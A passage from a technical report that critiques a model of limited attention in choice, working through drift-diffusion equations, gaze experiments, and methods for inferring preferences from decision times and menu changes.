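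This matters for noticing because the two models of gaze differ mainly in their predictions about the last look, while a gate mainly affects the first. Under random-onset gating, a longer first look gives the first snack a bigger head start, which would produce the leftover effect. But the effect is modest, and it would also appear if people looked longer at a first snack they liked.

*Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* reports an experiment in which people picked the circle with the most dots in some trials and the one with the fewest in others. They looked longer at whichever circle met the current goal, and looking longer at a circle made them more likely to choose it in both tasks. If gaze amplified the number of dots, looking at a circle should have made people less likely to choose it when the task was to find the fewest. Gaze was instead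 associated with evidence for the current choice, which is also what drift represents in Wei's model.

*Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* reports that gaze amplified signals of accumulated value in the pre-supplementary motor area, a region involved in preparing actions. This is what we would expect if gaze scaled the evidence for an option, but the influence could run in either direction, as it could between gaze and choice.

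Giving reduced weight to evidence for unattended options might also be a sensible way to decide. *Optimal policy for attention-modulated decisions explains human fixation behavior* derives the best way to choose where to look when unattended options give poorer information, and the resulting behaviour shows the same biases as people's. However, Zylberberg and colleagues found that models with optimal gaze make the same failed prediction about looking time.

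### Where looking and noticing come apart

All of these studies use gaze to measure attention, and for the question of unseen options the measure can go wrong in both directions.

People can notice an option without looking straight at it. In the three-second experiment, students' early looks landed on snacks that were slightly better than average, by 7 to 10% of the distance between the average snack and the best one on the screen, so they must have picked up a little information through peripheral vision. *Time to Pay Attention?* gives a clearer case. Participants chose between a sure amount and a gamble, both drawn as pie charts. Whether the sure option appeared as a gain or a loss influenced where they looked first, although they could not know in advance which side it would be on.

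How much people can learn about an option without looking directly at it depends on the display. In *Attention as foraging for information and value*, participants could not read a number more than a couple of degrees from where they were looking, so they had to look at each number in turn. When options are shown as text and prices, people probably don't know the details of an option they never looked at, but this is much less certain for a familiar wrapper in bright colours.

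The opposite error is to assume that someone who has looked at an option stays aware of it. Reutskaja and colleagues counted a snack as seen if a student looked at it for at least 0.05 seconds. Students chose the best snack 83% of the time if it was the last new one they looked at, but only 38% of the time if they had seen it four looks earlier. The researchers suspect that students remembered having seen something good but could not find it again. If so, this is the forgetting that Wei means to rule out, and it happened within three seconds.

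The biggest problem is that eye tracking doesn't show whether a person decided on an item before or after looking at it. A person might recognise a favourite chocolate bar from the corner of the eye, decide on it, then look at it and press the key. The eye tracker would record a look followed by a choice, and the trial would count as evidence that people choose only what they have looked at. Zylberberg and colleagues' model has this same sequence of decision, look and key press. Experimenters could prevent it by keeping each item covered until the person's eyes reach it.

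## Predicting the choice at a given moment

Wei ends the appendix example by claiming that, as time goes to infinity, "the net evidence converges to the item that the decision-maker prefers", and that the model cannot predict what people choose at any earlier time. Whether these claims hold depends on what ends the decision. An experimenter can demand an answer at a fixed moment, and the person then names whichever option is ahead. Alternatively, the person can answer when the net evidence reaches a threshold, so the moment of choice depends on the evidence.

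### When the experimenter sets the time

Suppose nobody stops early. Under Wei's equation, the net evidence at time t has a normal distribution with variance 2σ²t. If M(t) is its mean, then

chance of choosing a at time t = Φ(M(t) / (σ√(2t)))

In the running example, everyone notices option a immediately and option b at rate 1, with v(a) = 1, v(b) = 2 and σ = 1, so M(t) = −t + 2(1 − e^(−t)). The table gives the chance of choosing a, the worse option. The last column uses strict gating, where each person has a separate noticing time. Under strict gating, b adds no noise until a person notices it, and anyone who has not noticed it by the deadline chooses a.

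| Time of the forced choice | Everyone notices both at once | Wei's equation | Strict gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 61% | 80% |
| 1 | 24% | 57% | 66% |
| 2 | 16% | 45% | 47% |
| 5 | 6% | 17% | 20% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The model predicts the probability of each choice at intermediate times. Like the standard drift-diffusion model, it can't predict with certainty what one person will choose.

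Wei's pessimism makes more sense if the attention rule is unknown. With the same drifts, the rule most favourable to a is that nobody ever notices b, and the rule most favourable to b is that nobody ever notices a. Both satisfy time monotonicity. At time 1, the chance of choosing a is 76% under the first rule and 8% under the second. At time 5, it is 94% and 0.1%. Without further information about noticing, the range of possible predictions therefore widens over time, even though the noise matters less and less.

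### The condition missing from the long-run claim

In the running example the evidence does settle on b, because everyone eventually notices it. Wei's assumptions do not guarantee this, since time monotonicity allows a noticing weight to stay below 1 forever. If the weights approach limits w(a) and w(b), the long-run drift of the net evidence is

v(a)w(a) − v(b)w(b)

and the evidence settles on whichever option this favours, which need not be the better one.

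Suppose that v(a) = 1 and v(b) = 1.5, and that everyone notices a but the weight of b stays at one half forever. The long-run drift is then 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 in favour of a, the worse option. With σ = 1, the chance of choosing a at a fixed time is 79% at time 20 and 96% at time 100, and it approaches 100% as the time increases.

Averaged gating causes part of this. Suppose half the people notice b at the start, the other half never notice it, and each person accumulates only their own evidence. The first half eventually settle on b, the correct option, while the other half settle on a, however much time they have.

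The claim does hold if both weights approach 1, however slowly. Suppose the salience score of b has no drift, and b's noticing threshold and salience noise both equal 1. Everyone eventually notices b, but the average time to do so is infinite, so the average evidence b loses keeps growing. This loss grows only like the square root of time, while b's advantage grows in proportion to time. With v(a) = 1 and v(b) = 2, the average net evidence starts to favour b at about time 6, compared with 1.59 when people notice b at rate 1.

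### When the person sets the time

People who stop at a threshold usually choose well before the long run. With thresholds at 1 and −1, Wei's equation for the running example implies that 99% of people have chosen by time 2, shortly after the average net evidence would have turned in favour of b. Overall, 60% choose a, compared with 27% if everyone noticed both options at once.

The next table follows these people through time. Its last column covers only those who decide at that moment.

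| Decision time | Still undecided | Choose a, among those deciding now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 59% |
| 1 | 10% | 46% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 33% |

The share choosing a is 73% for the earliest decisions, when the drift of the net evidence is 1, and falls towards 27%, the share for a drift of −1. Even the last people to decide choose a, the worse option, 27% of the time, because they too stop as soon as the net evidence reaches 1 or −1. Wei's long-run claim therefore fails for choices made at a threshold, even though everyone eventually notices b.

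Later choices are more accurate here, although the threshold is constant. In the standard model accuracy depends on the threshold alone. Fudenberg and colleagues define p(t) as the chance of choosing a among people who stop at time t, and keep it apart from the distribution of stopping times. In this report's notation, their result for a constant drift μ and a threshold λ(t) that may change is

ln(p(t) / (1 − p(t))) = μλ(t)/σ²

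With constant drift, the option that most early deciders choose can never become the minority choice among late ones, whatever the shape of the threshold, because the threshold cannot be negative. In the running example, this reversal occurs at about time 0.8, so the statistical test that reconstructs the drift and threshold from choices and times would in principle detect the late start.

Accuracy can also fall with decision time. Let a be the better option, with v(a) = 2 and v(b) = 1, while people still notice a at once and b at rate 1. The net drift falls from 2 to 1 when they notice b. The earliest deciders choose the better option 88% of the time and the latest 73%. Researchers often read falling accuracy as a sign that thresholds shrink over time. According to *Parameter estimation of hyper-spherical diffusion models with a time-dependent threshold*, the evidence for shrinking thresholds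 is mixed. Noticing a worse option late would produce a similar decline even if the threshold stayed constant.

Setting a deadline doesn't guarantee that people use all the time available. In *Bounded Integration in Parietal Cortex Underlies Decisions*, Kiani, Hanks and Shadlen (2008) trained two monkeys to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. The dots appeared for between 0.08 and 1.5 seconds, and the monkeys could answer only afterwards. Up to about 0.42 seconds, their sensitivity improved with the square root of viewing time, as expected if they used everything they saw. After that it improved more slowly.

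The usual explanation was that the accumulator leaks, so early evidence fades. Kiani and colleagues tested this by slightly strengthening or weakening the motion for 0.2 seconds at a random point in each trial. Leak should make late pulses matter most, but in long trials they had less effect than early ones, which suggests that the monkeys had often already decided. A model with thresholds also fitted the monkeys' accuracy much better than one with leak.

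*Transient Oscillations of Neural Firing Rate* models monkeys' choices with a mixed rule. If an animal has reached a threshold by the time the stimulus ends, it keeps that choice; otherwise, it chooses by the sign of its evidence at that moment. *Multiple decisions about one object involve parallel sensory acquisition* notes that researchers can detect the earlier commitment only by disturbing the stimulus.

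The two rules give very different predictions for the running example. If people with thresholds of 1 and −1 have to wait until time 5 before answering, 60% choose a, compared with 17% if they keep accumulating evidence until time 5.

### Those still undecided are a selected group

People who have not yet chosen at time t are not a random sample, because their net evidence has stayed between the thresholds. If noticing differs between people, they may also have noticed different options from those who have already chosen.

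In the earlier group, everyone notices a, half also notice b at the start and the rest never do, with v(a) = 1, v(b) = 3 and λ = σ = 1. Under strict gating, people who notice both options decide faster than those who notice only a, so by time 1 only 12% of those still undecided have noticed b, compared with half of the original group.

The same sorting affects who decides at each moment. Among people who choose at time 0.2, 72% have noticed both options, compared with 27% at time 1 and 0.4% at time 3. Nobody has noticed or forgotten an option since the start, but an observer might conclude from these figures that people become aware of fewer options the longer they think.

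Wei's main model and appendix give the attention rule different meanings. Among people who stop at time t, the probability of having noticed only option a rises from 28% to 73% and then to almost 100%, which violates time monotonicity. Among everyone, whether or not they have stopped, that probability stays at 50%, so time monotonicity holds. A rule estimated from people who stopped at each moment therefore can't be used directly as the path of attention in the appendix equation.

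The time-average shortcut for gaze data, in which the drift depends on when the person stopped, has a related error. In the one-threshold model of Liu and colleagues, with a true drift of 2 until time 0.5, people have a 37% chance of deciding after that time, but the shortcut's formula gives 113%.

### Computing choices and times when the drift changes

The simple formulas for choice and mean decision time require a constant drift, but the drift changes when an option is noticed late. Researchers must instead compute the joint probability of choosing a given option at a given time, and they have three main ways to do this without simulating individual decisions.

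One is to follow the whole population at once. Let p(z, t) be the density of people who are still undecided at time t with net evidence z. It obeys the forward equation, which physicists call the Fokker–Planck equation:

∂p/∂t = −μ(t) ∂p/∂z + σ² ∂²p/∂z²

The first term on the right moves everyone with the current drift, and the second spreads them out through noise. *Psychophysical reverse correlation reflects both sensory and decision-making processes* gives the starting and boundary conditions. Everyone starts at z = 0, and p is zero at both thresholds because people who reach one leave the undecided group. The rate at which people choose a at time t is −σ² times the slope of p at λ, and the rate for b is σ² times the slope at −λ. Software such as PyDDM, introduced in *A flexible framework for simulating and fitting generalized drift-diffusion models*, solves the equation on a fine grid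 of times and evidence levels. It accepts drifts that change with time, so it can solve Wei's equation without modification.

Integral equations work with the moment of reaching the threshold instead. Take a person with a single threshold λ, such as someone who has not yet noticed b. If nobody stopped, anyone whose evidence was at λ at time t must have reached λ for the first time at some earlier moment s and then come back to it by t. So

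g(t) = ∫ f(s) g(t | s) ds

with the integral running from 0 to t. Here g(t) is the density of evidence at λ at time t when nobody stops, g(t | s) is the same density for someone who was at λ at time s, and f(s) is the unknown density of first reaching λ at s. Both densities g are known, so a computer can work out f one short step at a time. Two thresholds need two linked equations. Smith (2023), in *“Reliable organisms from unreliable components” revisited*, uses integral equations for a model in which each option has its own accumulator, which can't go below zero and levels off when the evidence is strong.

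Changing drift also matters outside models of noticing. *Vision for the blind* describes a task in which letters and other shapes gradually emerge from visual noise. The standard model fits the results only if the time needed for seeing and responding varies with the noise. A model whose drift and noise both grow over time fits without that adjustment.

Both methods are slow when the drift follows a different path in every trial, for example when each person notices b at a different moment. Liu, Fengler and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inference in First Passage Time Models*, avoid most of this computation by dividing each decision into stages with constant drift. Known formulas give the probability of reaching each threshold during a stage, and the distribution of evidence if neither has been reached. The next stage starts from that distribution.

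Random-onset gating needs only two stages. Suppose a person in the running example notices b at time 0.5, with strict gating and λ = 1.

1. Until time 0.5, the drift is 1, the noise is 1 and only a's threshold is open. The person chooses a during this stage with probability 36%.
2. At time 0.5, b's threshold opens, and with probability 2% the evidence is already below it, so the person chooses b at once.
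3. Otherwise the drift becomes 1 − 2 = −1 and the noise now comes from both options. The person starts this stage from wherever the evidence had got to, and ends by choosing a with probability 24% and b with probability 38%.

Overall, the person chooses option a 60% of the time. If people notice option b at rate 1, averaging over all the moments at which they might notice it gives 66%, compared with 60% from Wei's equation.

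Under averaged gating the drift changes smoothly, so it has no natural stages. Liu and colleagues subtract the accumulated drift, M(t), from both the evidence and the thresholds, which leaves pure noise and curved thresholds. In the running example, the thresholds become 1 − M(t) and −1 − M(t). At time 0.69 they are 0.69 and −1.31, so the threshold for a is easier to reach. By time 3 they are 2.10 and 0.10. The method then replaces the curves with short straight lines, for which formulas exist.

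On 50,000 simulated choices with shifting gaze, the stage method was more than a thousand times faster than PyDDM at the same accuracy. PyDDM also assigned a probability of zero to four choices in the data. Fitting the model's five parameters with the stage method took about a minute on 32 processor threads and gave a discount factor of 0.697, close to the true value of 0.7. With an accurate forward-equation solution, evaluating the data just once took over three hours. The stage method therefore removes most of the reason to use the time-average shortcut.

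### Recording the favourite at every moment

An experimenter can avoid part of the selection problem by asking people what they would choose at each moment, even before they are ready to decide. *Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) did this by making the payment time random. New York University students saw 10, 20 or 40 sums of money, each written in words as a series of three or seven additions and subtractions. They started with an option worth nothing and could change their selection at any time for up to two minutes. The computer then drew a random moment, weighted towards the first minute, and paid them whatever they had selected at that moment. Since any moment might count, it was in their interest to keep the best option they had found selected. The 76 students faced 1,066 sets of options in total.

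The students often missed the best option. Among those who finished before time ran out, the failure rate was 11% with ten simple options and 81% with forty complicated ones. But for almost 70% of the students, more than 90% of provisional choices fitted a pattern of never switching to a worse option, and 68 of the 76 did better on this measure than random switching would explain.

A model of noticing without noise predicts this, since a person who keeps finding options and always holds the best one found so far never switches to a worse one. *Search, choice, and revealed preference* (Caplin and Dean, 2011) gives the exact conditions under which a record of provisional choices could have come from such a search. Their companion chapter, *Enhanced Choice Experiments* (2010), identifies a switch from x to y and back to x as the pattern that most clearly rules it out. A drift-diffusion process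 between two options readily produces that pattern. If its drift is zero, the option ahead at time t is behind at time 2t a quarter of the time, and any second switch reverses the first.

The way the students stopped also fits the random-onset model. They tended to stop once they had found an option above a certain value, estimated at $9.54 with ten simple options and $15.54 with forty. This rule matched about 86% of decisions to stop or continue with simple sums and 78% with complicated ones, compared with 50% for guessing. A rule based on time did not fit. Students whose first selection was valuable stopped quickly, and those who switched most took longest, so someone who starts with a good option is less likely to find a better one.

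Caplin and colleagues then tested the opposite explanation, that students examined every sum but made errors adding. The errors had to be implausibly large to fit the choices, and even then the model predicted that students would do better with large and complicated sets than they did. It also could not explain why nearly all switches were improvements.

Using sums of money as the options makes this result more likely, because a student who has finished adding one up knows its value almost exactly. People are less sure how much they like a snack or a television, so their provisional choices could waver even after they have noticed every option. The method also records only the options that students selected, so a sum that someone worked out and rejected looks the same as one they never read. The random payment time also changes behaviour, since searching late in the round is less likely to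 affect what a student earns. In almost every condition, students found the best option less often than others who faced the same sums and were paid only for their final choice.

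## What choices and decision times reveal about preferences

Wei also claims that the model cannot identify preferences except in the distant future, and attributes this to the noise and the threshold. The claim is right when the analyst does not know the attention rule, but the reason is that a good option few people notice can produce exactly the same data as a poor option everyone notices. The standard drift-diffusion model also has noise and a threshold, yet an analyst with enough data on choices and decision times can still tell which option has the larger drift.

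A preference is identified if unlimited data would rule out every other preference. If two opposite preferences would produce the same data however many observations the analyst collected, neither is identified.

### Opposite preferences, identical data

Suppose λ = σ = 1 and everyone notices a at the start. In the full-noticing case, everyone also notices b at the start. In the quarter-noticing case, a quarter of people notice b at the start and the rest never notice it.

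| Case | v(a) | v(b) | Noticing weight of b | Net drift | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| full noticing | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | a |
| quarter noticing | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 | b |

Under averaged gating, both cases have net evidence 0.5t + √2W(t) and the same thresholds, so they give the same joint distribution of choices and times. In each, 62% of people choose a at every decision time, and the mean decision time is 0.49. Time monotonicity cannot distinguish the two cases because both noticing weights are constant in each.

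An analyst might hope for more from data in which noticing does change. In the running example, v(a) = 1, v(b) = 2 and people notice b at rate 1, so the drift of the net evidence is −1 + 2e^(−t). It favours a at first and b later, which looks like the mark of a better option that people noticed late. But suppose instead that v(a) = 5 and v(b) = 4. This time 60% of people notice a at the start and the others never do, while the noticing weight of b rises from 0.5 towards 1 as 1 − 0.5e^(−t). The drift is then

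5 × 0.6 − 4 × (1 − 0.5e^(−t)) = −1 + 2e^(−t)

which is the same at every moment, although a is now the better option. Time monotonicity holds here too.

This construction works for practically any drift path. The path can be written as one rising curve minus another, and the same large constant can be added to both, which leaves their difference unchanged. The first curve can then be read as v(a) times the noticing weight of a, and the second as v(b) times the noticing weight of b. The data fix only these products, so the analyst can set either drift slightly higher and the matching weight slightly lower. Time monotonicity on its own therefore never reveals the preference in Wei's equation. Capping the size of the drifts would rule out some of these explanations, but the quarter-noticing case shows that a reversal can go undetected even when the drifts are small.

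### The revealed drift

The methods that infer preferences from decision times assume that people have noticed everything. Fudenberg and colleagues, in *Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model*, begin with p(t), the share choosing a among people who decide at time t. They define the choice imbalance as

I(t) = [2p(t) − 1] × ln(p(t) / (1 − p(t)))

which is zero when the two options are equally popular and grows as choices become one-sided. In the notation used here, where σ is the noise on each option, the revealed drift and revealed boundary are

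μ/σ = √(average of I / mean decision time)

λ(t)/σ = ln(p(t) / (1 − p(t))) / (μ/σ)

The first formula follows from Wald's result. With constant drift, the log odds at time t are μλ(t)/σ², and the average net evidence of people who stop at t is λ(t)[2p(t) − 1]. The average of I over all decision times is therefore μ/σ² times the average final evidence, and the average final evidence is μ times the mean decision time. In the full-noticing case, the log odds are 0.5 and I is 0.122. Dividing I by the mean decision time, 0.49, and taking the square root gives 0.5, the true drift.

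Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a constant-drift model fits the data only if the revealed boundary is never negative and the two formulas together reproduce the whole distribution of decision times. If so, no other constant-drift model fits, apart from the arbitrary scale of the noise. Their test simulates decision times from the estimated drift and boundary and compares them with the observed ones. For a given constant accuracy and mean time, the model allows only one distribution of times, so a test based on averages alone would accept false models. The method allows a boundary of any shape, but it requires Brownian noise of constant size and fails if the drift is exactly zero.

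In the quarter-noticing case, the formulas also return a drift of 0.5 in favour of a and a boundary of 1, and the data pass the test perfectly. The revealed drift always favours the option chosen more often, so it can be right only when that option is also the preferred one.

Data on several pairs do not reveal the mistake either if the noticing weights are constant and the same for every pair. Fudenberg and colleagues add two conditions across pairs. The boundary must be the same for every pair, and the drifts must add up, so that the drift for a over b plus the drift for b over c equals the drift for a over c.

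| Option | Drift v | Noticing weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| c | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The net drifts are 0.1 for a over b, 0.1 for b over c and 0.2 for a over c, so the first two sum to the third. The analyst would mistake the products for values and rank the three options in reverse order.

### Dropping assumptions about the shape of the noise

In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) look for conclusions that hold for any distribution of the noise. In their model, the difference in value between two options varies from one occasion to the next. The person chooses whichever option has the higher value at the time, and chooses faster when the difference is larger. They define the preferred option as the one with the higher value on average.

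When preferences vary, choices alone reveal nothing about which option has the higher average value. The 2018 working paper gives the example of a safe payment of 1 against a lottery that pays 20 with probability 1/20. Risk aversion varies so that 60% of choices go to the safe payment, but the average value of the lottery is higher by 0.05. This happens because people who favour the safe payment favour it only slightly, while some who favour the lottery favour it strongly.

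Response times can show this asymmetry. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that if, at every moment, at least as many people have chosen x as have chosen y, then x is at least as good as y. Someone decides by time t exactly when the difference on that occasion exceeds some size d. So, for every d, a difference above d in favour of x is at least as likely as one above d in favour of y. Adding up the gap between these two probabilities over all d gives the average difference, which therefore cannot favour y.

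In the lottery example, the condition does not determine which option people prefer. Differences of at least 0.7, which produce the fastest choices, favour the lottery on 22% of occasions and the safe payment on 20%, but the final totals favour the safe payment. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly conclude that people prefer the safe payment.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also show that data from a standard drift-diffusion model, with constant or shrinking thresholds, always meet their condition, and that the condition then picks the option with the larger drift. In the quarter-noticing case, the data are those of a standard model with a drift of 0.5. Choices favor a by 62 to 38 at every decision time, so the condition wrongly declares a the better option. The method does not assume a particular shape for the noise, but it does assume that the noise averages zero, which is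 not true when people miss b.

If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank two options that nobody has compared directly. If people choose z over both x and y more than half the time, but hesitate more when choosing z over x, then x must be closer to z in value, and so better than y. The right measure of hesitation is a percentile of the response times. If people choose z over x 75% of the time, it is the time by which a third of the choices of z have happened, because (1 − 0.75)/0.75 is one third. Limited noticing distorts this comparison too. Under averaged gating, an option y that few people notice loses to z quickly and often, and so looks worse than an equally good x that everyone notices.

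### Mean choice divided by mean time

Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, use a simpler quantity. Code a choice as z = 1 if the person picks a and z = −1 if they pick b. In the standard model,

average of z / mean decision time = μ/λ

which is Wald's result rearranged, since the average of z is 2P − 1, where P is the chance of choosing a. To estimate preferences from many different pairs, they score a guess g for this ratio on each trial by tg²/2 − zg. The average score is lowest when g equals the average of z divided by the mean time. An analyst can make g depend on the features of the options, such as an amount and a delay, and choose the weights that give the lowest total score.

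The method makes few assumptions about the noise. The ratio stays the same if the starting point varies at random around zero, whereas maximum likelihood, the usual approach, then requires the distribution of starting points and becomes intractable. A starting point that favoured one option on average would bias the ratio, because part of the final evidence would have been there from the beginning.

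Echenique and colleagues applied the method to 100 people choosing between an immediate payment and $10 after a delay. They fitted each person's first 100 choices and predicted the remaining 40 or so.

| Model | Wrong predictions of choice |
|---|---|
| drift-diffusion, choices and times | 6.27% |
| drift-diffusion, choices only | 7.54% |
| race model with lognormal drifts | 12.15% |

Adding response times brings a small but real gain. For nearly 90% of people, using times as well as choices also gave a higher discount factor, meaning more patience, than using choices alone. Echenique and colleagues conclude that the usual choice-only method slightly underestimates patience.

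The model predicts response times less well than it appears to, because actual times varied less than it implies. About 95% of observed times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean, whereas roughly 80% would if the model had the right distribution and the options were close in value. The estimates of patience also assume that the amount and the delay enter the decision together, but Chen and colleagues found that people usually took in the amount first.

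### What the ratio measures when people miss an option

Under averaged gating the drift changes over time, but the ratio still has an exact meaning. Subtract the accumulated drift M(t) from the net evidence. What remains is pure noise with an average of zero, and the average is still zero when people stop, because nobody can time their stop by noise that has yet to arrive. Mathematicians call this optional stopping. It follows that

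λ(2P − 1) = average of M at the moment of decision

and dividing by the mean decision time gives

average of z / mean decision time = [v(a) × A − v(b) × B] / λ

Here A and B are the noticing weights of a and b, averaged over the time people spend deciding. The ratio therefore measures a difference in value after each option is discounted for inattention. When both drifts are positive, the ratio has the wrong sign if b is better but people notice it too little.

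In the running example, A is 1 and B is only about 0.29, because most people decide before they have much chance to notice b. With λ = 1, the ratio is about 0.4 in favour of a, while the true difference is 1 in favour of b. More data would make the estimate more precise but no closer to the true difference.

The same equation holds, with the weights replaced by the time a person has been aware of each option, if each person accumulates only their own evidence and both thresholds are always open. Under strict gating, the equation is no longer exact because a person who notices b late may already have evidence beyond b's threshold.

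The table applies the three methods to cases where b is better. The last column shows the earlier half-noticing group with v(b) = 3, under strict gating.

| Method | Quarter noticing | Running example, Wei's equation | Half never notice b |
|---|---|---|---|
| revealed drift | a, and the model passes the test | rejects the constant-drift model | rejects the constant-drift model |
| running totals of choices | a | a | no answer |
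| mean choice / mean time | a | a | a |

In both cases, most early deciders choose an option that only a minority of late deciders choose. This makes the revealed boundary negative, so the model is rejected. A rejection indicates that something is wrong with the model, but not which option is preferred. The example with v(a) = 5 and v(b) = 4 shows that in Wei's equation a reversal over time is compatible with either preference.

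### Knowing the attention rule

Suppose the analyst knows both noticing weights at every moment, written w_a(t) and w_b(t). The net drift at time t is

v(a) × w_a(t) − v(b) × w_b(t)

Its values at two times give two equations in two unknowns, which have a single solution unless the weight w_b(t) is the same multiple of w_a(t) at both times.

When the evidence for each option is weighted in proportion to the probability that people have noticed it, the data may not reveal which option they prefer, even to an analyst who knows those probabilities exactly. In the quarter-noticing case, an analyst who knows that exactly a quarter of people notice b can infer from the data that v(a) − 0.25v(b) = 0.5. This fits v(a) = 1 and v(b) = 2, where b is better, but also v(a) = 0.6 and v(b) = 0.4, where a is better. If people are always equally likely to have noticed either option, the net drift is the common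 weight times v(a) − v(b), so its sign correctly shows which option they prefer.

In the running example the weights are not proportional, since everyone notices a immediately and the weight of b rises over time. When someone decides very early, their accumulated evidence must have moved to the threshold in nearly a straight line, so the log odds of choosing a among very early deciders are approximately λ/σ² times the average drift so far. Among the earliest deciders, nobody has noticed b, and 73% choose a, so the log odds are 1 and v(a) = 1. Among those who decide at time 0.1, the log odds are 0.90. The noticing weight of b has averaged 0.048 by then, so v(b) is about (1 − 0.90)/0.048, or 2.

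This works in theory but would be too imprecise to use with a small sample. About 71% of the people who decide at time 0.1 choose a, and an error of one percentage point in that figure would change the estimate of v(b) by about 1. Fitting all the decisions at once would be much more precise, but the estimate would still depend on how the odds change with time. A shrinking threshold also changes the odds, so the analyst has to know the threshold's shape or assume that it is constant. The analyst must also assume Brownian noise of constant size, which in Wei's equation has its full strength even for an option the person hasn't noticed.

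Experimenters can know the attention rule most reliably by imposing it, for example by showing a at once and b after a fixed interval, much as Chen and colleagues staggered the presentation of amounts and delays. Choices made before b appears depend on v(a) alone, and later choices depend on both drifts.

### Recording what each person saw

With eye tracking, an analyst can use each person's own noticing history instead of an average noticing weight. People who saw both options at the start are the simplest to analyse because the standard model applies to them. In the half-noticing group, 12% of these people choose a, so their log odds of choosing a are −2 and the revealed drift correctly favours b.

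Choices by people who notice b later need more careful analysis, because these people already have evidence about a when they notice b. In the running example, a person who notices b at time 0.5 under strict gating has already chosen a in 36% of cases. In the remaining cases they choose a about 38% of the time, compared with 27% if they had noticed both options at the start. An analyst who treated these choices as if both options had been noticed together would estimate the difference in value at half its true size. When the options are close in value, the earlier evidence about a could even make it look like the better one. The two-stage calculation of Liu and colleagues avoids this error because it tracks the evidence through both stages.

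The records help only under further assumptions. The analyst has to treat the first look as the moment of noticing, though noticing may come earlier or later, and has to decide whether b adds noise before it is noticed. Tastes must also be unrelated to the order of looking. If people who like b look for it first, the choices of those who saw it early will overstate how much the population as a whole likes it.

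Gaze data can also be treated as evidence about preferences. In *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 30 people as they compared mobile phone contracts. In their model, a long look at a criterion indicates that the person cares about it, and a slow response indicates that two contracts are close in value. With a model of noticing, the analyst instead has to remove the effect of attention before inferring preferences.

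### Changing the menu

Observing how choices change when an option is removed can also separate liking from noticing. Manzini and Mariotti prove that in their model, where people choose the best option they have noticed, choices from every possible menu uniquely determine both the ranking and every probability of noticing, even without data on decision times.

Removing options one at a time reveals how people rank them. If people prefer a to b, removing b leaves the share choosing a unchanged, because b never drew choices away from a. Removing a raises the share choosing b. For example, if people notice a with probability 0.4 and b with probability 0.9, 40% choose a whether or not b is available, but the share choosing b rises from 54% to 90% when a is removed. These changes show that people prefer a, even though more of them choose b when both are available.

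The noticing probabilities come from the people who notice nothing and take the default. Write d(a,b) for their share when the menu contains a and b. Then

γ(a) = 1 − √(d(a,b) × d(a,c) / d(b,c))

where γ(a) is the probability of noticing a. Let people notice a third option c half the time. The three default shares are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The square root of 0.06 × 0.30 / 0.05 is 0.6, so γ(a) is 0.4, as it should be. The calculation does not even require knowing which option people prefer.

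The formula cannot be used without a default. Wei's attention rule assumes that everyone has noticed at least one option, so everyone chooses something. A laboratory experiment that forces a choice also removes the default, because people offered only option a must take it, whether or not they would have noticed it in a shop.

The theorem also assumes that people never misjudge the options they have noticed, so all the randomness comes from attention. In a forced choice with drift-diffusion noise, removing either option raises the share of the other, so each would seem to be ranked above the other, which Manzini and Mariotti's axioms rule out. The probability of noticing an option must also be the same in every menu. Observing every menu is demanding, since three options make seven nonempty menus and ten make 1,023.

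If the noticing weights in Wei's equation were constant and the same in every menu, changing menus would not separate an option's drift from its weight, because the two enter the equation only as a product. Under strict gating, noticing also determines which options a person can choose. Someone who has noticed nothing takes the default, however good the options are, and an analyst can count those people.

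Wei objects on practical grounds that menus rarely change in data from real shops. Changing them often is costly for firms, and some major products never leave the shelf, so the data never include the comparison that would rank two such products. Online shops, however, routinely record how long each customer takes to choose.

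## Inferring preferences from decision time without changing the menu

Wei's main proposal, the random attention span model, infers preferences from those records of decision time instead of from changes to the menu. As in the drift-diffusion example, people notice options gradually, but the model has no noise. The menu can be any size, and people choose the best option they have noticed, so every mistake comes from not noticing a better one.

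The data are choices grouped by how long people took to decide. Wei writes π(a|t) for the share who choose a among people who decide at time t, such as customers who buy a television after exactly five minutes. If everyone ranks the options the same way, π(a|t) is the probability that a is the best option noticed by a person who decides at time t.

*A Random Attention Model* (Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues, 2017) points out that a model with no restriction on attention fits any choices, because each person could have noticed only the option they chose. Wei restricts attention by assuming time monotonicity.

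### Time monotonicity with more than two options

For a set of options A, let α(A|t) be the probability that a person who decides at time t has noticed nothing outside A. Time monotonicity requires that, for every A and every t earlier than t′,

α(A|t) ≥ α(A|t′)

In other words, the chance of having noticed at least one option from any given group never falls. In particular, no single option becomes less likely to be noticed. Wei gives a three-option example in which the condition holds for each option separately but fails for a pair.

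| | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the people have noticed | only a | a and b |
| The other half have noticed | b and c | only c |

In both periods, half of the people have noticed a, half have noticed b and half have noticed c. But the share who have noticed at least one of a and b falls from 100% in period 1 to 50% in period 2. If everyone ranks a above b and b above c, nobody chooses c in period 1 and half the people choose it in period 2. So people who take longer make worse choices on average, although no option becomes harder to notice.

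Wei attributes this pattern to some people forgetting b. Time monotonicity rules out the pattern but not all forgetting, because it restricts only the proportions in the population. The results below still hold, because they require only the inequality.

The condition holds, for example, when everyone sees the options in the same order, such as a, then b, then c. It also holds when people notice each option independently and never forget it, as in Manzini and Mariotti's model with noticing probabilities that rise over time. In that case, α(A|t) is the product of the probabilities of having missed each option outside A, and each of those probabilities can only fall.

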